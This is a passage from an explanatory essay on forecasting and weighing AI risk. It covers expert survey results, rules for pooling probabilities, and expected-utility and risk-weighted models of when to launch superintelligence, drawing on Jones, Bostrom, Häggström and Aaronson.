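|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% |
| On balance good | 26% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 2% |
| Total | 99% | 75% |

The averages add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because every respondent's answers did. The medians add up to only 75%, so they can't be anyone's forecast. For example, if three people were each certain of a different outcome, the median for all three outcomes would be 0%.

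The averages are also a better guide to what individuals think about the middle. In 2022, researchers gave the two extremes a combined average of 38%. If more than half of them had given the extremes at least 76%, that average would have been above 38%. So at least half left more than 24% for the three middle outcomes, and the average left was 61%. Most of these forecasts are wide, but they don't put almost no probability on the middle, as Dichotomy requires.

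Omar should compare these figures with the first row of his tree, since the researchers also assumed that very capable AI arrives. In that row he gives only 10% to the middle outcomes, far less than the average researcher did. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because a future he calls extremely good might be "on balance good" to someone else.

### How the answers have changed

Müller and Bostrom asked a nearly identical question in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Their respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 28% to one that is good on balance, almost the same as the averages ten years later.

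Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome from AI fell from 20% to 10%. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%.

Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but the new respondents probably don't explain the fall, because researchers from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, did another round in 2024 but hadn't released the results when the journal published the 2023 paper.

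### What the answers cover

An "extremely bad" outcome could be extinction or some other disaster. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace writes that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and lists this ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses. "Extremely good" is at least as vague. Common-sense utopia would surely count as rapid growth in human flourishing, yet it scores 80 with a low ceiling on value and close to 0 on a linear scale. So when a researcher gives 60% to "extremely good", we don't know how much of that 60% belongs near the top of anyone's scale.

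The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if little is done about them. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these forecasts are less alarming than they seem next to the monthly panel's 10% by 2100. Adding the 18 probabilities together would also be a mistake, since several of these outcomes could happen at once.

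Small changes in a question can also change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and asked others how likely humans' *inability to control* AI was to cause it. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the median answer to the second question was 10%, compared with 5% for the first.

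If one person had given both answers, they would be incoherent in the same way as Ruth. But different people gave them, so the difference could be partly luck. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 51% for the narrow question and 47% for the broad one. Because people tend to give round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The two medians are best treated as roughly the same answer.

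The wording mattered much more for dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

A change of wording can change what a number measures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) initially reported early results from the monthly panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But panelists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 25%. The institute later reworded the result to match the question.

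### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If worried people were more willing to answer, the results would be too gloomy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement think this focus on existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

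AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar loss of power. That is strong evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the 5%, but weaker evidence about the 64% who gave weight to both extremes. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so the survey probably overstates the weight on the extremes. The effect is slight because women made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

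A self-selected audience can give very different answers from AI researchers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the broad extinction question before the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.

Even a perfectly representative group of experts can be wrong. In 2025, the median expert on the monthly panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2030. According to the post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Claude and Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

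One surprise doesn't discredit a forecast of 20%, since events with that probability should happen one time in five. But this surprise, that AI became capable sooner than most experts expected, is a reason for Omar to raise his 80% for the first stage of his tree. It is weak evidence about whether powerful AI would turn out well.

### False peaks from answer ranges

Some polls ask people to choose a probability range instead of giving a number. Grace and colleagues did this when they asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for its choices. The most common answer was "unlikely", which stood for 10% to 40%. The last column of the table shows how a group would answer if its members' probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

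| Range | Respondents | Respondents per percentage point | If answers were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10% to 40% | 35% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 40% to 60% | 20% | 1.0% | 20% |
| 60% to 90% | 15% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Above 90% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |

"Unlikely" was the most common answer partly because it covers 30 percentage points, while the range below it covers only 10. If we divide each range's share of answers by its width, the lowest range has the highest result.

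The last column is even more misleading. A bar chart of it would have peaks at 10% to 40% and 60% to 90%, with a dip between them. A reader might wrongly conclude that the group had split into optimists and pessimists, but the dip appears only because the middle range is narrower than the ranges beside it.

Dividing by width would fix this, but nobody knows the widths of the five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". "More or less neutral" may cover a narrow part of the value scale and "on balance good" a very wide one. A chart with tall bars at the ends and a short one in the middle might therefore show only that the middle outcome covers a narrow range.

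### Unsure people and divided groups

Suppose ten people score the future from 0 to 100. Five are pessimists whose forecasts are bell curves centered on 20, and five are optimists whose curves are centered on 80, all with a standard deviation of 10. The group's average forecast has two peaks, with only a 2% chance of a value between 40 and 60, but nobody in the group holds that forecast, since each person's own has a single peak.

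In a second group, each of the ten people holds the two-peaked forecast. Their average forecast is the same as the first group's, although they all agree and each is very unsure.

The variance of an average forecast has two parts:

*total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' averages*

The first part is the uncertainty within each person's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between people. For the divided group, the total is 100 + 900 = 1,000, so 90% of it comes from disagreement. For the second group, the total is 1,000 + 0 = 1,000, so none of it comes from disagreement.

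The optimists and pessimists in the first group can't all be nearly right, so they have good reason to compare evidence. An experiment on what would change forecasters' minds, covered later, tests how much this helps. The members of the second group don't disagree with each other, so they need new evidence from the world.

Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast explained 49% of the variation on the monthly panel, and disagreement between experts explained the other 51%. Among the general public, uncertainty within forecasts explained only 37%. One expert wrote of being torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and thinking that people are deluded about how special human intelligence is. Another called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

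The even split comes from questions such as how many work hours AI will assist with, so it may not hold for the value of the long-run future. The 2023 survey is better evidence on that, because its respondents themselves divided 100% among the possible outcomes. Many individuals gave weight to both extremes, and forecasts also varied between individuals, from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic.

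### Combining 50% and 1%

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose one adviser tells Omar that AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, another says 1%, and he trusts them equally. The simplest rule is to average the two, which gives 25.5%.

Another rule averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the first adviser's odds are 1 and the second's are 1/99. Averaging their logarithms amounts to multiplying the odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of about 0.1, or a probability of about 9%.

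Averaging the probabilities is right if Omar thinks one adviser has the correct figure but he can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 50% or 1%. Averaging also keeps the probabilities of a set of outcomes adding up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues chose averages over medians when panelists divided 100% among scenarios.

The weakness of averaging the probabilities is that the result barely depends on how confident an optimist is. If the second adviser said 0.01% instead of 1%, the average would fall only from 25.5% to 25%. Averaging the log odds would take the answer from 9% to 1%, which seems fairer to someone with excellent reasons for confidence. But someone who is merely overconfident would lower the answer just as much, and an adviser who said 0% would force it to 0%, whatever anyone else thought.

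When new evidence arrives, the rules also differ in whether the result depends on when Omar combines the forecasts. Suppose both advisers learn something that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their odds rise to 9 and 1/11, or probabilities of 90% and about 8%. Averaging the log odds gives 47% whether Omar combines the forecasts before or after the update. Averaging the probabilities gives 49% if he combines them afterward, but 75% if he combines them first and then updates the result.

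The simple average has a good defense against this seemingly serious objection. The first adviser thought the news much more likely than the second did, so when it arrives, Omar has reason to trust the first adviser more. If he adjusts their weights accordingly, he gets 75% either way.

When whole forecasts are combined, the number of peaks in the result can depend on the rule used. Averaging the optimists' and pessimists' bell curves from the divided group leaves peaks at 20 and 80. The logarithmic rule averages the logarithms of the curves' heights and rescales the result, which gives a single bell curve centered on 50. That curve gives a 68% chance of a value from 40 to 60, although every member of the group puts that chance at about 2%.

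A rule that can give a range of outcomes more probability than any member does is hard to accept if the aim is to find out whether the future is likely to be middling. The simple average can't do this, so it is the safer rule for judging the shape of a forecast, as long as nobody mistakes that shape for any one member's opinion. For a single yes-or-no event, the choice between the two rules is closer, and Omar would do well to calculate both figures and see whether his decision depends on the difference.

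Neither rule can give a forecast more extreme than the most extreme adviser's. Suppose Omar and two advisers all start at 50%, and the advisers each move to 80% based on entirely separate evidence. Each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together it should multiply Omar's odds by 16 and bring him to 94%, but both rules give 80%. This matters less for forecasts about AI, since most experts have read the same arguments.

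### When the probability itself is uncertain

A forecaster can break a catastrophe into steps instead of asking other people for its overall probability. Suppose the catastrophe requires three things to go wrong in turn, and the forecaster thinks the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |
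| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1/8 | 72.9% |

The average risk is 12.5%. But there is a 50% chance that the true risk is below 1%, and only one case in eight is worse than the average. Some people conclude from calculations like this that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the average is too high.

The first half of that conclusion depends on treating the steps as unrelated. If the same unknown fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, makes all three steps likely or all three unlikely, the two middle cases disappear. The risk is then either 0.1% or 72.9%, with equal probability, and the average is 36.5%. People who disagree about AI often disagree about every step in the same direction, which suggests the steps are related.

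The second half doesn't follow even if the steps are unrelated. For a single gamble, the chance of catastrophe is the average. If Omar draws one of eight bags at random and then one ball from it, his chance of a black ball is the average share of black balls across the bags, even if most bags contain hardly any. A person who has to accept or refuse the gamble today and cares only about average results should use 12.5%.

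The spread matters when someone can find out which case is true before deciding. Suppose a safeguard would remove the whole risk, but buying it is as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. With an average risk of 12.5%, it is worth buying. If research could first reveal the true risk, people would buy the safeguard only in the two worst cases, which together have a 50% chance of being true. On average, they would lose 2.5 percentage points from buying the safeguard and 0.35 from the small risks they accepted in the other cases. Their total loss would be 2.85 points, compared with 5 if they bought the safeguard without doing the research, so the research is worth up to 2.15 points.

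The spread also matters when a risk recurs. If civilization faces a known 12.5% risk in each of ten decades, its chance of surviving them all is 0.875¹⁰, or about 26%. If the risk is instead one of the four in the table, unknown but the same every decade, the chance of survival is about 63%. The average risk in the first decade is 12.5% either way. But when the risk is unknown, most of the danger comes from the highest of the four, under which civilization almost certainly fails early. Under two of the four risks, its chance of surviving all ten decades is above 90%.

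## Weighing the gamble by expected utility

If a middling future scores 50, Omar's forecast averages 57.5. That average is higher than the score of a treaty that rules out powerful AI and guarantees the middling future. But the outcomes in his forecast range from very good to very bad, while the treaty carries no risk. Whether that should matter to Omar depends on how he chose his scores.

The standard rule is to maximize *expected utility*. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the chooser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. If Omar set his scores by which gambles he would accept, they are already utilities and include any caution about risk, so the spread of outcomes gives him no further reason to sign.

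Scores can also measure an amount of something, such as years of life, money or happy star systems. People often care less about each extra unit than about the one before, and when they do, a wider spread around the same average lowers a forecast's expected utility.

### What a curve does to a wide forecast

Suppose the scores are amounts and utility is the square root of the amount. The all-or-nothing forecast then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a certain 25, although its average is 50. The gamble is worth less than its average because rising from 50 to 100 adds only 2.9 to utility, while falling from 50 to 0 subtracts 7.1.

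| Forecast | Average | Standard deviation | Worth the same as a certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Half on 21, half on 79 | 50 | 29 | 45 |
| Even spread | 50 | 29 | 44 |
| All or nothing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The second and third forecasts have the same average and standard deviation, but the even spread is worth slightly less because it includes amounts near zero, where the curve is steepest. So the standard deviation doesn't fully determine the penalty. Economists often estimate the penalty by multiplying half the variance by a measure of how sharply the utility curve bends at the average. Subtracting this estimate from the average gives 46 for the even spread, which is close to the true value. The estimate is least accurate for all or nothing, the kind of forecast many people have about AI, where it gives 37.5 instead of the true 25.

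If Omar's scores are amounts, his own forecast has an expected utility of 0.45 × 10 + 0.25 × 7.07 = 6.27, which is the utility of a guaranteed 39. The treaty guarantees 50, so he should now sign it. If his scores came from gambles, he shouldn't take the square root.

### The break-even rule

Many arguments about AI involve a simpler gamble, with ruin on one side and a good future on the other. Let ruin have a utility of 0, the good future *G* and the status quo *S*. If the chance of ruin is *p*, the gamble has an expected utility of (1 − *p*) × *G*. This is more than *S* when

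*p* < 1 − *S* / *G*

If ruin has a utility of 0, the status quo 50 and the good future 100, the gamble is worth taking up to a 50% risk of ruin. If the status quo has a utility of 80 instead, the limit is 20%. The limit depends only on the ratio of the status quo's utility to the good future's, so people should accept less risk the more of the good future's utility they already have.

A ceiling on utility also limits how much risk is acceptable. If life today provides six sevenths of the maximum possible utility, no amount of wealth can justify a risk of ruin above one seventh, or about 14%. Without a ceiling, a large enough prize can justify any risk short of certain ruin. Linear views have this problem, which is called fanaticism.

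If ruin from AI means something worse than extinction, with a utility of −*B*, the limit becomes (*G* − *S*) / (*G* + *B*). With *G* at 100, *S* at 50 and *B* at 100, it falls from 50% to 25%. The status quo can also carry risks. In Omar's tree, powerful AI brings a 55% chance of an extremely good future and a 10% chance of a middling one, compared with 5% and 85% without it. If a middling future has a utility of *m*, powerful AI is better when 55 + 0.10*m* is more than 5 + 0.85*m*. This is true when *m* is below about 67, which means Omar values a middling future at less than about two thirds of the best one.

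### Ten percent growth and a yearly risk of extinction

Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but could kill everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption forever.

Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the extinction risk for each year of use and *c* consumption per person. After *T* years, consumption is *e*^(*gT*) times what it was, and the chance of survival is *e*^(−*δT*). One more year brings a risk *δ* of losing the whole utility *u*(*c*). It also adds *g* × *c* to consumption, and each added unit is worth the marginal utility *u*′(*c*). People should stop when the two balance:

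*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is roughly 6 today. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. The AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

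How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with a number *γ* (gamma). Each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^*γ*, so it halves that value when *γ* is 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter when *γ* is 2. Utility has a ceiling only when *γ* is greater than 1.

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The value reaches 10 when ln(*c*) is 4, which requires consumption to rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. With a *γ* of 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

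| Curvature (*γ*) | Rise in consumption at 1% yearly risk | Years of use | Total extinction risk | Choice at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% | Never start |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% | Never start |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% | Never start |

At a 2% yearly risk, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is already below the value of a year of life, so nobody with average consumption should start the AI. With logarithmic utility, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 40 years to zero as the yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.67%. Jones chose 1% and 2% only as illustrations, and no one can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell which is closer.

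The more cautious rows have better support. With logarithmic utility (*γ* = 1), a chance of infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of economics assumes a *γ* above 1.

Rich and poor people should also choose differently. Someone who consumes half the US average and has a *γ* of 2 values a year of life at 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 times their yearly consumption, well below 5. Even at a 2% yearly risk, they would want to run the AI for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. The average American would want it never to start, but the same decision applies to both.

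### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
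|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a *γ* of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Without ordinary growth, the limit would be 14%, because life at today's consumption already has six sevenths of the maximum utility. Ordinary growth would provide half of the missing utility, which halves the limit.

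This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because a person who can't get much more out of each year can still benefit from having more years. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate acts as a further discount, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%. A steady stream of utility is worth its yearly amount divided by this total rate, so the future becomes a third more valuable. By the break-even rule, that alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

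Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the total discount rate to 0.55% if death rates stay the same and 0.05% if they halve. For a *γ* of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction now destroys more value. If death rates halve, it rises from 30% to 91%.

That 91% depends partly on a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. Jones also gives a case in which the same number of people are born each year and lifespans double. With no discounting, the acceptable risk is then 50%, which is still very high, but the difference shows how much the assumption about births can affect the result.

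Jones leaves out safety research and the option to wait until the risk is lower. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, all these limits are too high.

### Bostrom's 97%

Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in 2024 to include safety progress during a pause. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about waiting for such progress, and in it Bostrom weighs the gamble for people alive now. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison its critics make, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

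The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. If superintelligence ended aging, people might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which would give them a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *p* is the probability that launching causes extinction, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any extinction risk below 97% is acceptable by this measure.

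This is the break-even rule with life-years as utility, and the threshold is large because the gain in years is large. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

Discounting future years greatly lowers the threshold for launching immediately rather than never launching. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The threshold falls from 97% to 1 − 18/33, or about 44%, because most of the original figure came from centuries that a person with a 3% discount rate hardly values.

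### How long to wait

A risk below 97% doesn't mean that people should launch now, because they could wait for a safer system. Suppose safety work reduces the remaining risk by a steady percentage each year. Waiting improves the odds of a successful launch, but some people die before it happens. The benefit and the cost balance when the risk reaches

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, and launching and waiting are equally good when the risk is 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 3%.

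The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add further assumptions one by one. With 10% safety progress a year, the best delays are:

| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Add life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
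| Add curved utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The discount lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. Better lives after launch shorten the delay, since each year of waiting postpones them, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount and 10% safety progress, people should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, even if life after launch would be infinitely good. Above that level, safety work improves their chance of reaching that life faster than deaths and discounting reduce its value.

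Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still worthwhile. If progress is very fast, the safety work is soon done. If there is no progress, waiting gains nothing, so people should launch the AI immediately or never.

For the last row of the table, Bostrom uses a *γ* of 0.26 for years of life, based on studies in health economics. This makes the utility function only slightly curved, so someone who had it would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling their remaining lifespan. Anyone who finds that reckless should prefer a more curved function, which favors longer delays.

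### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one version of the model, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk of extinction from launching it today would be 50%, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists and launch when the risk has fallen to about 20%. If people could make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan would be to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. They would accept six more percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years earlier.

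This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. It assumes the burst of safety progress, and it depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment while competitors are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer may have only a few months' lead.

The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate during it. If AGI is already available with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause in this version is 6.3 years. If near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate, the best pause falls to 2.6 years. If medicine lowers the death rate to one in 1,400 before launch, the best pause rises to 18 years, or to 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch early after good results and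 wait longer after bad ones.

The paper doesn't recommend a particular policy. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military projects, creating a powerful enforcement regime or becoming permanent. These are reasons to be careful about how to pause, but if a well-run pause is possible, they don't justify accepting a higher risk at launch.

### Whose future counts

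Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of the analysis, although much of his earlier work was about them. One commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom had told an earlier commenter that this perspective doesn't cover everything people should care about, but may be one part of a more plausible moral view.

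The omission greatly affects the delays. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, as in a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. Ordinary deaths are then not a reason to avoid waiting, but the risk of extinction from other causes is. If that other risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, waiting is best until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. In Bostrom's basic model, launching becomes best after eight months.

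Bostrom and some commenters point out that most people and governments care much more about those alive today than about distant generations. One commenter cites a survey in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people can care less about future generations and still care whether there are any.

Suppose each person values humanity's continuation as much as *F* extra years of their own life, and humanity will continue unless superintelligence destroys it. The threshold for launching now rather than never is then 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 1,400 years, the threshold falls from 97% to 49%. It falls to 10% when *F* is about 12,200 years. Moderate concern for the future therefore rules out the most extreme gambles, but only very strong concern rules out all large gambles this way.

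### Who benefits and who consents

A population average also hides conflicts between people with different life expectancies. With safety progress of 10% a year, someone with 8 years left to live should want to launch at any risk below 54%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk is now 50%, the first person should want to launch today and the second to wait nearly 13 years.

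Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. An opposing view is that a life is largely complete by about seventy, which would favor the young and a later launch. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

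These comparisons assume that everyone shares the benefits. If only a tenth of people received 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives for no gain.

So it matters who decides whether to take the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also doubts that the model reflects what people want. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would reject even 1% and wonder why anyone was asking.

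In reply to a similar objection under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a surgeon can work out the tradeoffs of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation. But launching a superintelligence would endanger people who refused the risk, which surgery on one patient doesn't do. Even a majority vote would leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had rejected.

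Häggström's angriest charge is that the paper is a "motte-and-bailey", meaning that it invites a bold conclusion but lets its author retreat to a modest one. Bostrom can say that the calculations only show what follows from one moral view, while policymakers may read them as advice to hurry. The charge is only partly fair, because the paper states its narrow perspective near the start and in its conclusion. But the sentence that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" doesn't mention that limit, and people could easily quote it alone.

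### What happens without superintelligence

The 97% also depends on people having only 40 years left to live if superintelligence is never launched. Medical research, perhaps with the help of more limited AI, might extend their lives. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the threshold for launching now instead of never would fall only to 86%. But with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay would grow from eight months to almost 16 years.

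Bostrom accepts this point and says that an effective anti-aging treatment could justify waiting as long as 50 years. But the main models use a constant death rate, because Bostrom doubts that medicine will improve that quickly without AGI. Someone more optimistic about medicine should therefore accept a longer wait for superintelligence.

The models also treat death as the worst result. If a failed launch could leave people trapped in lives worse than death, the break-even rule with −*B* applies, and the acceptable risk is lower.

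### Why the thresholds are so far apart

Jones and Bostrom use the same rule but reach limits as different as 5% and 97%, because their calculations differ in how the status quo compares with the good future. In the table, the rows for Jones use a *γ* of 2.

| Model and benefit | Status quo as a share of the good future | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400 years instead of 40 | 3% | 97% |
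| Bostrom: the same, with a 3% discount | 56% | 44% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the deaths | 71% | 29% |
| Jones: 10% growth alone | 95% | 5% |

More money adds little utility for people already close to the ceiling, while extra centuries of life add a lot for people who would otherwise die within decades. Most of the gap between the first and third rows comes from the assumed lifespans and the discount. If Jones used Bostrom's lifespans and kept the 1% discount, longer lives alone would justify a 69% risk.

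None of these limits is an estimate of how likely ruin is. A person who thinks extinction quite unlikely can still oppose a launch because the benefits seem small to them, and a person who thinks it quite likely can favor a launch because they are old or ill.

### The Faust parameter

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in 2023 that it might be as high as 2%. By the break-even rule, a parameter of 2% would mean that he values a world with those answers only about 2% more than a world without them.

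Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% Faust parameter, which depends on what he values, for his p(doom), which depends on what he expects to happen. He then gave his p(doom) as well, as the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and it also happened to be about 2%.

Although both figures are 2%, Aaronson was not necessarily at his limit, because he gave a similar or higher probability to the same race playing a central part in saving humanity. He also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes this century well above 2%. If AI is about as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, the overall chance of survival barely changes, and the decision can rest on its other benefits. He favored going ahead with AI research, "with extreme caution".

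## Deciding with risk aversion or with vague probabilities

Expected utility lets Omar be cautious in only one way, by valuing each extra happy star system less than the one before. Once he has set his utilities, a 10% chance of an outcome must count exactly a tenth as much as a certainty of it. Some philosophers think a reasonable person can be more cautious than that. Expected utility also requires a probability for every outcome, which someone who shares Hinton's doubts may be unable to give.

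### Weighting outcomes by rank

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit Shapwick Heath, where she is sure to see 49 new species, or Leighton Moss, where she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has. She thinks these cases are equally likely. Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50, so by the standard rule she should go there. But taking the certain 49 seems quite sensible.

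The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows this choice. Sheila ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst one, since she is sure to do at least that well. For each better outcome, she takes the gain over the outcome below it and multiplies that gain by a weight, which depends on her chance of doing at least that well. Then she adds everything up. With three outcomes, the formula is:

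*u*₁ + *r*(chance of at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(chance of *u*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂)

The risk function *r* turns probabilities into weights, and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.35. Leighton Moss is then worth 0 + 0.35 × 100 = 35 birds, so Sheila goes to Shapwick Heath. Any exponent above 1.03 leads to the same choice.

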